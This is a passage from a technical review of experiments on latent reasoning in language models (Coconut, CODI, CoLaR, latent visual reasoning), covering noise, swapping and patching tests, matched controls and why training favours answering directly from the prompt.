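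### Overwriting the vectors with noise

Overwriting keeps the number of positions the same and changes only what they hold. Cui and colleagues added random noise to the latent vectors once latent reasoning had finished, just before the answer. For comparison, they did the same to the last token of a written chain. The table shows accuracy without and with noise:

| Method | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, ProsQA | GPT-2, GSM8K | GPT-2, ProsQA |
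|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0% → 20.6% | 99.4% → 99.4% | 34.1% → 3.8% | 97.8% → 89.0% |
| CODI | 55.6% → 27.5% | 100.0% → 99.6% | 43.6% → 8.9% | 80.8% → 80.8% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0% → 10.1% | 100.0% → 97.6% | 42.2% → 7.1% | 80.6% → 75.6% |
| CoLaR | 25.2% → 3.3% | 98.2% → 60.9% | 18.4% → 2.8% | 77.5% → 46.8% |
| Written chain | 61.7% → 0.0% | 90.6% → 0.4% | 43.6% → 0.1% | 81.0% → 0.0% |

Cui and colleagues interpret the remaining accuracy as a sign that the latent models use shortcuts, since accuracy collapses for written reasoning. The high scores on ProsQA support this. Llama with Coconut still gets 99.4% right after noise overwhelms its latent reasoning, so it can't need the information the noise destroyed.

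The low scores are much less informative because the noise is enormous. It has a standard deviation of 100 in each dimension, so in GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 dimensions, its typical length is

100 × √768 ≈ 2,770.

The average latent vector in GPT-2 has a length of about 24, so the noise is more than 100 times as large. The same is true for Llama. Such inputs don't occur in training, and the written-reasoning results on ProsQA show that they can disrupt more than a model's reasoning. A model that had lost only its reasoning should still be able to guess between the two categories and score about 50%. The models scored 0.4% and 0.0%, so they had evidently stopped giving either category as an answer.

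The arithmetic scores may have the same problem. GPT-2 with Coconut scored 3.8% with noise, about half the 7.7% that Aswal and colleagues measured after deleting the latent steps. The scores could also be off in the other direction if the noise reached only the last latent vector. The model could then still attend to the earlier vectors when answering, and some of the remaining accuracy would come from them rather than from the direct route.

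Li and colleagues ran a gentler test, replacing one latent vector at a time with zeros and counting how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, several models changed 10% to 20% or more of their answers, depending on the step. On CommonsenseQA, the figure was mostly below 10%. Models built on stronger base models changed fewer answers on both. But zeros can themselves break a model, as they did with Kshirsagar's chess model, and the count also includes answers that changed from wrong to right.

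Whether replacing the latent steps lowers a model's accuracy can depend on what replaces them. For each of four models that reason about images, *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found at least one uninformative replacement that left accuracy roughly the same. One such replacement is enough to show that a model can do without the content of its latent steps, even if other replacements lower its accuracy.

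### Swapping in vectors from other problems

Vectors from another problem avoid the trouble with noise because the model produced them, so they have a normal size and form. But they may mislead the model, so swapping them in is a test of influence. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) swapped the five latent steps of Coconut models between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. It tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and also swapped written chains.

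LLaMA 3 8B scored 60.9% with its own latent steps and 61.0% with latent steps from other questions. Swapping its written chains cut its score from 62.8% to 43.4%. Falcon 3 7B had the largest drop among the latent models, at 3.4 points, but lost 46.8 points when its written chains were swapped. The latent steps still had some effect, since LLaMA 3 8B changed 17.9% of its answers when they were swapped, but the changes for better and worse cancelled out.

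Zhang and colleagues also nudged the vectors in a direction associated with a particular personality, by the smallest amount that would change how a simple classifier labelled them. Nudging the written reasoning raised the share of LLaMA 3 8B's replies that showed the intended personality from 26% to 100%, while nudging the latent steps raised it from 3% to 3.75%. A test with harmful requests gave a similar contrast for two of the four models.

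They conclude that Coconut's latent steps are placeholders, but their models had learned latent reasoning only on PrOntoQA. That training gave the latent steps no role in answering exam questions or adopting a personality, and models hardly need them even on PrOntoQA. The experiments show that latent reasoning learned on one easy task doesn't transfer to others, but they don't show what would happen on a task where training had made the latent steps useful.

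Swapping latent steps can strongly affect other models. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* took the latent steps that models produced for deliberately altered questions and used them with the original questions.

In this 2026 paper, CoLaR's accuracy fell from 27.3% to 1.0%, while RoT, another latent method, fell only from 24.3% to 23.7%. A model with written reasoning fell from 70.7% to 35.3%. CoLaR's latent steps therefore strongly influence its answers, which is consistent with its collapse when Cui and colleagues removed them.

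### Planted cues

If a model doesn't reason through its latent steps, it may be relying on superficial patterns in the data. To test how readily a model trained with Coconut learns such patterns, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaMA 3 8B on MMLU questions with the options rearranged so that C was correct about 75% of the time. They then tested it on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly across the options. When the model was wrong, it chose C about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 30% after training on the original questions.

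A second experiment used HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. Each training question came with an added passage that was about the correct answer but didn't identify it as the answer. The model trained on these scored nearly 100% when the test questions had passages about the correct answer, 13% when they had no added passage, and almost zero when the passage was about a wrong answer. A model trained without the added passages scored slightly above 60% in all three cases.

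Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the latent steps. In the first round of training, when the model still wrote out all its reasoning, passages about wrong answers accounted for about 20% of its answers to those questions. From the second round, when the latent steps began, the figure was close to 100%. But by then the model had also trained on the planted passages for longer, and there was no comparison model that wrote out its reasoning for the same number of rounds. Any model trained on a cue that predicts the answer almost perfectly would probably learn to use it. The experiments show that latent steps don't prevent a model from learning shortcuts, but they don't show that latent steps make such learning more likely.

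### Backup routes

A model may use the direct route only when its latent steps are removed. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge this possibility for ProsQA, where their models could be doing some kind of search, either in the latent steps during a normal run or while reading the prompt.

Removing the latent steps forces the model to use any backup route it has, so replacing them with convincing but wrong vectors is a better test of which route it normally takes. Suppose the correct answer is that Tom is a lempus, but the replaced steps lead to scrompus. If the model still answers lempus, it probably reaches the answer without the latent steps in normal runs too.

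Liang and Pan ran the reverse test, repairing a damaged run. They corrupted the input to CODI models and then copied in latent vectors from an uncorrupted run, which restored much of the accuracy on short chains of dependent lookups. Because these vectors come from the model's own normal runs, the result is hard to explain as damage from unusual vectors. It shows that the model can use the contents of its latent steps to produce the answer.

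## Matched controls and tracing intermediate values

Removing the latent steps from a trained model shows how much the model relies on them, but not how much it gained from feeding hidden states back. Coconut differs from a model trained only to answer immediately in three ways: it has extra positions before the answer, its training includes written solutions, and each latent step receives the result of the previous one. Only this feedback adds serial depth. To measure its effect, researchers need a matched control, which is a model with the same data, training schedule and number of positions but no feedback.

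### One model that answers in three ways

The three-mode design that Dilgren and Wiegreffe borrowed deals with the difference in training. Shen and colleagues had compared CODI with a model trained on answers alone. But CODI's student run shares its weights with a teacher run that learns to write solutions, and the answer-only model never had that training. The researchers who devised the three-mode design therefore trained a single Llama 3.2-1B model with CODI in all three modes. They trained it on GSM8K-style arithmetic and CommonsenseQA, and also tested it on two other sets of arithmetic word problems, MultiArith and SVAMP:

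| Test | At once | Written | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.7% | 42.1% | 41.6% |
| MultiArith | 67.8% | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| SVAMP | 45.8% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.2% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The latent steps helped with arithmetic but made no difference on questions of everyday knowledge. They added 4.9 points on GSM8K, whereas Shen and colleagues found a gap of almost 25 points in their comparison with an answer-only Llama model. The two set-ups differ too much to subtract one figure from the other, but training on written solutions probably accounts for a good part of the larger gap.

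This design can't separate feedback from extra positions, because the immediate mode has neither. A control for feedback has to keep the positions.

### Fixed tokens in place of feedback

The placeholder model that Aswal and colleagues trained is such a control for Coconut. It goes through the same training stages and has the same number of positions before the answer, but a learned vector that doesn't depend on the problem takes the place of the feedback at each one. They also trained a mixed-stage Coconut, which keeps the feedback but draws 30% of its training updates from stages other than the current one. The table shows accuracy with the latent steps (or placeholders) and after their removal:

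| Model | GPT-2, ProsQA | GPT-2, GSM8K | Llama, ProsQA | Llama, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% | 99.6% → 99.6% | 33.2% → 12.1% |
| Placeholder | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% | 99.8% → 99.8% | 26.8% → 3.9% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% | 99.8% → 99.8% | 51.7% → 49.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% | 99.8% → 99.8% | 44.6% → 23.5% |
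| Written chain | 79.0% | 41.9% | 96.8% | 53.3% |

Comparing the first two rows shows how much feedback helps in Coconut. On ProsQA, it added 2.6 points with GPT-2 and none with Llama. On GSM8K, it added 9.3 points with GPT-2 and 6.4 with Llama. Hao and colleagues' comparison with pause tokens, which is nearly the same experiment, found a gain of 10 points with GPT-2. So feedback seems to help with arithmetic.

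Sequential latent reasoning helps much less than the removal test suggests, however. Removing the latent steps lowered Coconut's score by 28 points with GPT-2 and 21 with Llama. Removing the placeholders from the Llama placeholder model lowered its score by 23 points, although they had never carried a result from one step to the next. A model can therefore fail badly without its extra positions even if it does no sequential latent reasoning.

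The mixed-stage model's results are harder to interpret. With GPT-2 it did better without its latent steps, and with Llama it came close to written reasoning with or without them. Aswal and colleagues conclude that whether a model needs its latent steps depends on the task, the training and the base model. A simpler explanation may be that the model writes its reasoning out when it is given no latent steps. Stage 0 of Coconut's training teaches it to write the whole solution, and repeatedly returning to earlier stages keeps it in practice. Its scores of 39.1% and 49.4% are also close to those of the models trained on written chains. If so, the test compared latent steps with written ones, not with an immediate answer.

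### The search pattern in models without feedback

Hao and colleagues cut Coconut's latent reasoning short and examined the probabilities it gave to different categories. From these, they inferred that it searches several paths at once. Aswal and colleagues repeated this test across the ProsQA test set. After k latent steps, they made the model continue with the word "Every" and recorded the probability of each category k links from the start. If the model runs a breadth-first search, the probability should at first be spread over several candidates and then concentrate on those that lead to the answer.

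In the table, a spread of 0 means one candidate has all the probability, and 1 means all candidates are equally likely. "Correct" is the share of problems where the most probable candidate was right. All three models use GPT-2.

| Steps | Coconut: spread | Correct | Placeholder: spread | Correct | Mixed-stage: spread | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 65% | 0.51 | 65% | 0.46 | 91% |
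| 2 | 0.48 | 63% | 0.48 | 72% | 0.32 | 89% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 85% | 0.23 | 89% | 0.37 | 87% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 93% | 0.13 | 97% | 0.38 | 71% |

Both Coconut and the placeholder model show the expected pattern, even though the placeholder model has no feedback to advance a search. The mixed-stage model has feedback, yet its accuracy falls with each step. The pattern seems to come from the training stages. At stage k, Coconut has to write the next step of the solution after its latent steps, so a model trained this way learns to have the right category ready by then, whatever method it uses. The mixed-stage model gave the correct category a probability of 0.84 even before its first latent step, which fits the suggestion that it remained ready to write out its reasoning.

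Coconut could still be searching, since two models can produce the same probabilities in different ways. But its latent vectors don't look like a search that advances one link at a time. On ProsQA, Aswal and colleagues tried to predict each latent vector of the GPT-2 model from earlier ones, and no predictor they fitted did meaningfully better than copying the previous vector. The vectors changed more in the few directions that most affect the answer.

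Finding intermediate results at the latent positions was equally weak evidence of latent reasoning. The researchers converted the hidden states at these positions into tokens and counted how often they matched an intermediate result from the written solution. With GPT-2, the placeholder model had matches at 62% of positions, compared with 45% for Coconut and 42% for CODI, though CODI solved many more problems. With Llama, the original model, given latent positions without any latent training, had matches at 31% of them, about the same as CODI at 30%. Coconut had matches at 73% of positions and solved 33% of problems, while the mixed-stage model had matches at 9% and solved 52%.

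### Can one vector hold several candidates?

*The Illusion of Superposition?* tests the parallel-search claim in three kinds of model. In this paper, "superposition" means a hidden state that represents several possible continuations at once.

The first kind has no latent training. Soft Thinking averages the embeddings of the likely next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the average back into the model. The researchers tried this with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, then replaced single averages with the embedding of the most probable token. The hidden states barely changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). But the replacements removed little information, because the token probabilities had a mean entropy of 0.18 nats, roughly that of a 96–4 split between two tokens. The experiment therefore provides little evidence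 about whether a model could use a more even mixture.

To find out, they gave the smaller Qwen2-1.5B equal mixtures of random tokens. Its predictions still narrowed to a few tokens in the last layers, while those of a copy with random weights stayed spread out. They attribute the narrowing to training on next-word prediction, which rewards a model for committing to one token. However, a network with random weights spreads its predictions for any input, so the contrast doesn't show that the trained model had discarded the alternatives in its earlier layers.

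The second kind is the usual Coconut model, a pretrained GPT-2 fine-tuned on ProsQA. It scored 99.0% with six latent steps and 96.6% from the question alone. On five-step problems, the final answer was the most probable category before the first latent step and remained so throughout. By contrast, a model trained on written chains favoured the correct next category until the last step. *The Illusion of Superposition?* concludes that Coconut finds the answer in a single pass and then copies it through the latent steps.

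Only the third kind, small models trained from scratch, showed signs of superposition. The task was a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 symbols, and the main model had two layers. At intermediate latent steps, it gave the highest probability to the correct next node but left a good deal for neighbouring nodes that led nowhere. As the previous section noted, deeper models lost less when they had to answer without their latent steps:

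| Accuracy | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With latent steps | 94.5% | 96.2% | 80.7% | 61.6% |
| Without | 13.8% | 16.0% | 62.8% | 63.0% |

Shallow models seem the most likely to spread a search over several passes. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of latent vectors with node embeddings, also in two-layer models, supports this.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Guessing between ProsQA's two candidates would give 50% accuracy, so a model that scores 13.8% must often be naming something else. This may be because training taught the model to name the first node on the path after one latent step, the second after two, and so on. Without latent steps, the model may lack the cue to give the final answer. The 12-layer model lost no accuracy without its latent steps, but it scored only 61.6% with them, so it may have failed to learn the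 task rather than found a successful shortcut.

Aswal and colleagues also found this kind of evidence, a spread of probability over neighbouring nodes, in their placeholder model. Testing a two-layer placeholder model would show whether a model with so few layers needs feedback to produce the pattern.

### Copying hidden states between runs

To trace causes, Aswal and colleagues ran each model on one problem, then on a partner problem with a different answer. They copied hidden states from the first run into the second, a technique called patching, and measured how far the model's predictions returned to those of the first run:

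recovery = 1 − D(first run, patched run) / D(first run, partner run)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A recovery of 1 means the patch completely restored the original predictions, and 0 means it had no effect.

For GPT-2 with Coconut on ProsQA, the average divergences imply that patching the whole prompt recovers about 90% and patching all the latent steps recovers 7%. On GSM8K, patching the prompt recovered 52%, while patching the latent steps recovered 69% even though the prompt still described the other problem. Patching any one of the first three latent steps recovered about 40%, but patching the last recovered only 7%. Patching an early step has an advantage because later steps can use the restored information.

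These results show that much of the information behind Coconut's arithmetic answers passes through its latent steps, but not that one step builds on another. Patching the placeholder model's extra positions recovered about 43% on GSM8K, even though those positions have no feedback. The result also varies with the base model, since patching all of Coconut's latent steps recovered only about 20% with Llama.

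To find which parts of a latent vector matter, the researchers computed how small changes in the vector affect the error on the answer. They then kept the smallest set of directions that accounted for 95% of this sensitivity. GPT-2's vectors have 768 dimensions, but for Coconut this set contained about 12 directions on ProsQA and 127 on GSM8K. Deleting the sensitive directions cut Coconut's GSM8K accuracy from 35.7% to 9.2%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 34.6%. This test gives much cleaner evidence than removing the steps, because it leaves the positions and most of each vector in place.

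On ProsQA, deleting the sensitive directions changed nothing, but amplifying them a hundredfold changed 34% of the answers, compared with 1% for random directions. Aswal and colleagues therefore argue against sorting latent steps into used and unused. They think influence comes in degrees, and that a model can ignore a latent step in practice but still be able to respond to it.

The arithmetic results support the idea that latent steps can influence answers to varying degrees. The ProsQA result supports a weaker conclusion, because a hundredfold amplification creates vectors that the model would never produce itself. At tenfold amplification, only 0.2% of answers changed. The latent steps could disrupt the answer when amplified enough, but they contributed almost nothing at their normal strength.

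### One value through a two-hop problem

In grade-school arithmetic, researchers have to guess which intermediate values a model computes. Liang and Pan's modular task avoids this, because every value is known. For a list of numbers x₁, x₂, … the model has to compute

s₁ = x₁, sₜ = (sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1) mod 50

With the inputs 7, 3 and 4, the intermediate result is s₂ = 7 × 3 + 1 = 22. The answer is 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which is 39 modulo 50. The three-layer CODI model takes its six latent steps between an opening and a closing marker.

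For the patching experiment, they corrupted one input by doubling it. If the 3 becomes a 6, the intermediate result changes to 43 and the answer to 23. They then copied in one hidden state at a time from the uncorrupted run and counted how often the original answer returned. Patching the first latent step restored about 80% of the answers, and patching the second restored about 70%. Patching later steps restored none. When they doubled the last input instead, patching the latent steps didn't help, but patching the answer position after the second layer restored every answer. The model gets the 4 directly from the prompt and combines it with the 22 at the end.

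The attention-blocking experiment asked where the answer position reads the 22. Blocking its view of both markers and all six latent steps cut accuracy from 100% to 3.8%, as the first section mentioned. Liang and Pan then unblocked one of these positions at a time:

| Only position left open | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Opening marker | 4.9% |
| Latent step 1 | 87% |
| Latent step 2 | 97% |
| Latent step 3 | 94% |
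| Latent step 4 | 80% |
| Latent step 5 | 47% |
| Latent step 6 | 28% |
| Closing marker | 4% |

The fifth step is enough for 47% of the problems, but patching it has no effect because the four earlier steps still hold the corrupted value, and the answer position can still read them. Blocking removes those competing copies.

The most telling results concern the opening marker, which comes before any latent step. A simple classifier could decode the 22 there after the second layer, and patching the marker at that point restored every answer. Swapping in the marker's hidden state from a problem with a different intermediate result changed the answer to match in 90.1% of cases, a higher rate than at any latent step.

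So the model does the first multiplication in its ordinary pass over the prompt, before latent reasoning starts, and the second at the answer position. The latent steps only carry the first result, 22, to the answer position, and add no sequential work to the calculation. This particular model still needs them, because its answer position can't get the value from the marker alone.

### Longer chains

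With three hops, the latent steps appear to do more. In most runs, s₂ became readable early in the latent steps and s₃ around the closing marker. Patching followed the same order, working best at the first few latent steps when x₁ or x₂ was corrupted and at the closing marker when x₃ was. The last input again went directly to the answer position. These results suggest a calculation that moves forward from one pass to the next, though in some runs only s₃ was readable.

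From four hops on, only the last one or two intermediate results remained readable. In a seven-hop problem, for example, s₆ appeared in the early latent steps and s₇ in the later ones, but s₂ to s₅ did not appear. Liang and Pan found the same pattern at 31 hops, and it made little difference whether the model had one latent step or twenty.

They explain this through information that the task itself throws away. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so most of what came before no longer matters. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and merge different values in this way. The model can therefore often predict the answer from a rough summary of the early inputs and the last few exact ones. With a prime modulus, no multiplier merges values, and every input continues to matter. The table shows accuracy for three-layer models on lists of up to 32 numbers:

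| Modulus | Immediate answer | CODI | Written chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 5.4% | 8.7% | 100% |
| 47 (prime) | 2.1% | 8.3% | 90.9% |
| 48 | 45.6% | 91.1% | 100% |
| 49 | 8.5% | 20.0% | 100% |
| 50 | 25.8% | 44.0% | 100% |

The results for 49 support the explanation. Although 49 isn't prime, only 6 of its 48 multipliers merge values, and CODI did almost as badly as with a prime. A second task, in which each instruction looks up the next of 50 states in a table, gave a similar result. When every instruction kept all the states distinct, the readable trace disappeared on long problems.

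CODI's failure doesn't mean that the problems exceed the model's serial depth. With a prime modulus, the updates combine into functions of the form a × s + b, which make up a solvable group, so a circuit of constant depth could compute the answer at any length. A method that fits within the model's depth might therefore exist, but CODI doesn't learn one. Models trained on written chains do learn a method that works.

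CODI's lead over the immediate-answer model also doesn't establish that feedback helped, because only CODI was trained on the written intermediate values. When Liang and Pan removed the loss that aligns the two runs, the late values remained readable. When they also stopped training the model to write out the values, the latent steps no longer reliably contained them. A matched control would keep the training on written values but replace the latent steps with fixed tokens. Readable values alone wouldn't show that feedback helped, because one three-layer model trained only on answers also had them, at the positions of the input numbers.

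The three-mode researchers also traced intermediate values in a larger model, Llama with CODI, using three-step word problems. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 more members, and each of the 8 then recruits 2, adding 16 for a total of 24. The model stored the 8 in its third latent vector and the 16 in its fifth. Replacing either vector with an average from other problems with the same value did not lower accuracy, but using an average from problems with a different value did.

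They also averaged hidden states over many versions of each problem to obscure the numbers in the prompt. The model then almost never answered correctly, but restoring its original latent vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. So for some problems, the latent steps held enough information to finish the calculation without the numbers in the prompt. The order of the values suggests that the model works through the problem in steps, but it could have computed the 16 from the prompt in one pass. A more direct test would be to replace the 8 with another number and check whether the 16 changes to match.

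### Influence between latent steps

Li and colleagues came closer to testing whether one step builds on another. They set a single step to zero, let the model continue, and measured how much its predictions for the correct answer changed at each later step. In written chains on GSM8K, steps mostly influenced neighbouring steps, as expected if each sentence continues the last. Latent steps had more long-range links. In Coconut, an early step often had its strongest effect on the final one, bypassing those in between.

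This is evidence against the simple view that each latent step passes its result to the next. It doesn't rule out sequential work, since a later step can attend to any earlier one and may depend on a result from several steps back. The method also measures changes in the predicted answer rather than in intermediate values, and zeros can disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to the content they replace.

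The same researchers looked for competing answers in StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. They kept questions on which repeated sampling gave both answers, then measured the support for each answer at every latent step. When they scored the two answers in a fixed template, one dominated from the beginning. But when they read the latent states through a separate probing prompt, both had substantial support until the last step. Whether a model appears to represent several answers at once can therefore depend on how the experimenter reads its latent states.

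### Better chess without useful latent content

Kshirsagar's chess model contrasts with the arithmetic models because its performance improved while the content of its latent steps remained irrelevant. Qwen3-14B first learned from 12,002 positions with written explanations, after which 38% of its moves were legal. Training with latent steps raised this to 48%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 61%, compared with 52% for reinforcement learning with written reasoning. False claims of checkmate fell from 28 in 100 positions to 19 and then to none. Move quality, judged against a chess engine, stayed flat.

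Replacing the latent steps with noise or a fixed vector did no harm. Deleting them hurt performance slightly, though for the final model this effect was statistically clear only in a test ten times as large. Padding the input back to its original length didn't prevent the drop. Kshirsagar concludes that latent reasoning improved the model mainly by changing its weights during training, and that the model doesn't use the latent vectors when it plays.

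The replacement tests support only the second half of that conclusion. Testing the first half requires a matched control, because the gain in legal moves might have come from the extra training and the reward for legality, with the latent steps contributing nothing even then. Training a model through the same stages with fixed tokens in place of the latent steps would distinguish between the two explanations.

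## Why training favours answering straight from the prompt

A training loss depends on the text a model outputs, not on how the model arrived at it. If a model can work out the answer from the prompt in one pass, it can reach the same loss with or without its latent steps. *Mental Imagery That Matters* (Luo, Dugad and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about models that reason with images, but the argument applies equally to text.

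### Two models with the same loss

In the causal model from the first section, the answer depends on the prompt x and on the latent steps, which themselves depend on x. Write h(x) for all the latent steps that the prompt produces. The loss on the correct answer y is

L = −log P(y | h(x), x)

Now take a second model that computes the same probabilities directly from x, and keeps them whatever vectors h stand in the latent positions:

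P′(y | h, x) = P(y | h(x), x) for every h

The two models have the same loss on every training example. More data wouldn't distinguish them, because training only ever pairs each prompt with its own latent steps. In statistical terms, the loss doesn't identify whether the model uses its latent steps.

In the pointer puzzle, both models would output F, one from its last latent step and the other straight from the arrows. Their outputs would differ only if someone replaced the third latent step with one that represents E.

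The argument assumes that a model can compute the answer in one pass. If one pass isn't enough, a model that used its latent steps could reach a lower loss.

So far, this shows only that the loss permits the direct route. To see why training tends to take it, consider the gradient that reaches latent step t. If z stands for the model's output scores, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂hₜ = (∂L/∂z) × (∂z/∂hₜ)

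The second factor measures how much the output changes when the latent step changes, including through later steps. When training starts, the model hasn't learned to use anything in the latent steps, but pretraining has already taught it to attend to a prompt. As the model learns to answer from the prompt, the second factor can shrink towards zero, and the gradient shrinks with it. With almost no gradient, the second latent step isn't trained to represent B, so it never becomes useful. Luo and colleagues therefore regard this state as stable. Conversely, a model that already uses informative latent steps can keep getting a gradient that improves them.

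### How much the latent steps add

Luo and colleagues describe the outcome in terms of conditional mutual information. This is the amount that one quantity tells us about a second, beyond what a third has already told us. A model ignores its latent steps when

I(y; h | x) ≈ 0,

where y is now the model's output. Once we know the prompt, the latent steps tell us nothing more about what the model will answer.

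Taken literally, this measure is always zero for Coconut, because the prompt and the model together determine the latent steps. This is true even if the answer depends entirely on those steps. The measure becomes useful only when the latent steps vary while the prompt stays the same, as when an experimenter replaces them.

Suppose we keep the arrows in the puzzle fixed and insert third latent steps from runs that ended at B, D, E and F, each equally often. If the model ignores the inserted step, it answers F every time, and the conditional mutual information is zero. If the model reads its answer off the inserted step, it answers with the letter where that step's original run ended, and the conditional mutual information is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

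Luo and colleagues ran a test of this kind on four image-reasoning models, with 100 samples each. They deleted the latent vectors, shuffled them or replaced them with those from another sample, then measured the probability of the model's original answer. In most conditions, this probability changed little, and less than when they did the same to the written reasoning. The small effect of the latent vectors is more informative than the larger effect of the written text, which is unsurprising because the text may already state or nearly state the answer.

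### Latent steps that repeat the image

Training data can make the direct route more or less attractive. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* examines four models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, called LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn. Unlike Coconut, these models have a target for each latent vector. It usually comes from a crop of the input image that shows the detail in question. Their first stage of training minimises

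L = text loss + γ × (distance between the model's latent vectors and the targets)

The second term makes the latent vectors resemble the crop, but doesn't require the answer to depend on them. The full image also already contains everything in the crop.

The researchers replaced the latent vectors with zeros, noise or vectors from an unrelated image, or skipped them. They tested six versions of the four models on three benchmarks. In each of the 18 combinations, at least one of these changes did not significantly lower the model's score. Testing only one change could still mislead. On a fourth benchmark, one version of Monet fell from 70% to between 33% and 42% with noise, zeros or no latent vectors, but still scored 70% with vectors from an unrelated image.

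Giving LanteRn the ideal latents (the target vectors) hardly helped either. On a benchmark that matches its training data, it scored 78% with its own latents, 79% with ideal ones and 78% to 80% with replacements. The poor quality of its own latents therefore can't explain why they made no difference.

To test whether better data would change this, the researchers retrained LanteRn in three settings. The first used the original images. The second masked the relevant region of each image but still took the ideal latents from the unmasked crop, so only the latents contained the missing detail. The third used puzzles with Tetris-like shapes. The model was shown a shape and a rotated copy, and had to choose which of four options showed another shape after the same rotation. The ideal latents came from an image that demonstrated the rotation.

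| What the model received | Original images | Masked images | Rotation puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal latents | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| Its own latents | – | – | 33% |
| Latents from an unrelated image | 78% | 61% | 30% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% | 26% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% | 25% |
| Pause tokens (separately trained model) | 79% | 59% | 34% |

With the original images, a model trained with pause tokens did as well as one given ideal latents, so training could gain almost nothing from using the latents. On the other two tasks, replacing the ideal latents reduced accuracy sharply, and on the puzzles it fell to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The same architecture can therefore learn to depend on latent vectors if they contain information that is missing from the prompt or hard to compute from it.

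The rotation result is weaker evidence about multi-step reasoning. In the paper's sample problem, the label of the intermediate image combines the third shape with the correct rotation, so the ideal latents appear to encode a picture of the answer. The model then only has to match that picture to an option. This would be like giving the model F in the pointer puzzle.

### Ignored latents and poor latents

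When the rotation model had to produce its own latents, it scored 33%, about the same as the pause-token model. The paper distinguishes *latent bypass*, where the answer doesn't depend on the latents, however good they are, from *latent representation collapse*, where the model can use good latents but produces poor ones.

Both failures can produce the same result in a removal test. If a model's own latents are worthless, removing them barely lowers accuracy, even when the model relies on that position for its answer. Supplying ideal latents separates the two cases. With the original images, this didn't improve accuracy, which points to a bypass, but in the rotation puzzles it raised accuracy from 33% to 86%. This test can't be run on Coconut or CODI because nobody knows what their ideal latent vectors would be.

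The models' own latents were a poor match for the ideal ones. For each of 300 images, the researchers ranked all the ideal latents by their similarity to the one the model produced. The right one was among the top ten at most 10% of the time, compared with 3.3% by chance. In the rotation puzzles, the model did no better than chance. Its latents differed little between puzzles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to one another.

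### Accuracy rises as answers stop following the path

Testing a finished model can show that it ignores its latent steps, but not when it started to. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) tested Coconut throughout its training on ProsQA. They changed one sentence in each of the 405 test problems where a single change could make the other candidate correct, and a search program confirmed each new answer. In the question about Tom, for example, changing "Every brimpus is a lempus" to "Every brimpus is a scrompus" would make Tom a scrompus.

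They define *counterfactual responsiveness* as

P(answer to the edited problem is the new correct one | answer to the original problem was correct)

With GPT-2, accuracy on the original problems rose from 72.8% to 90.6% over stages 2 and 3 of the curriculum, while responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Most of the fall, about 31 percentage points, came in the first epoch of stage 3. In two further training runs, responsiveness fell by 45 and 39 points in that same epoch. At the checkpoints with the best validation scores, responsiveness was 16.6% for Coconut and 3.8% for CODI, compared with 72.5% for written chains and 0.3% for a model trained to answer immediately.

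Late in training, the model scored 97% on problems with an edit that left the answer unchanged, but 21% on the same problems with an edit that changed it. If the answer-changing edits had simply confused the model, guessing between the two candidates would have given 50%, so it must often have chosen the old answer because of something the edit left in place.

This affects how we should interpret Coconut's high ProsQA scores without latent steps. If the model reliably followed the links in a single pass, it would also follow the edited link. On many problems, it seems to rely on a cue in the data instead when it answers straight from the prompt. Jin and colleagues don't identify the cue. They note that the model may have trouble generalising to edits that change the answer, although ProsQA's own generator could have produced every edited graph.

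A model whose answer changes when the problem is edited isn't necessarily using its latent steps, since it could follow the edited path in a single pass. Two separate tests therefore changed only the latent steps. Replacing them all with noise of the same magnitude changed 13.9% of answers early in the curriculum and none near the end. Swapping them between the original and edited versions of each problem changed only 2 of 2,430 answers across three checkpoints.

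One of those checkpoints came at the end of stage 2, when the model still followed most edits. The remaining written steps are a more likely reason for this than the latent steps, which can hardly have been responsible. Stage 3 removes the last written step from problems with three-step solutions, and responsiveness to edits dropped most on those problems. When Jin and colleagues extended stage 2 by six epochs, responsiveness held steady until stage 3 began. Once the model was no longer trained to write out the links, it came to rely on whatever else predicted the answer.

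Open-ended arithmetic problems showed a different pattern. During training on GSM8K problems, the share of answers that noise changed rose from 64% to 87%. For a model trained on the same problems with two answer options, it fell from 32% to 10%. Two options may let a model recognise the more plausible number without calculating it. But the two models were trained separately, and the wrong options came from several sources, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the format.

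Repetitive training data can also encourage shortcuts. Yerram and colleagues found that over half of the GSM8k-Aug training problems share 100 structures. When they left some of the structures with three-step solutions out of training, CODI scored 27% on problems with those structures. Their own method, which trains each latent step to predict a few written tokens, scored 43%.

### Why the curriculum helps

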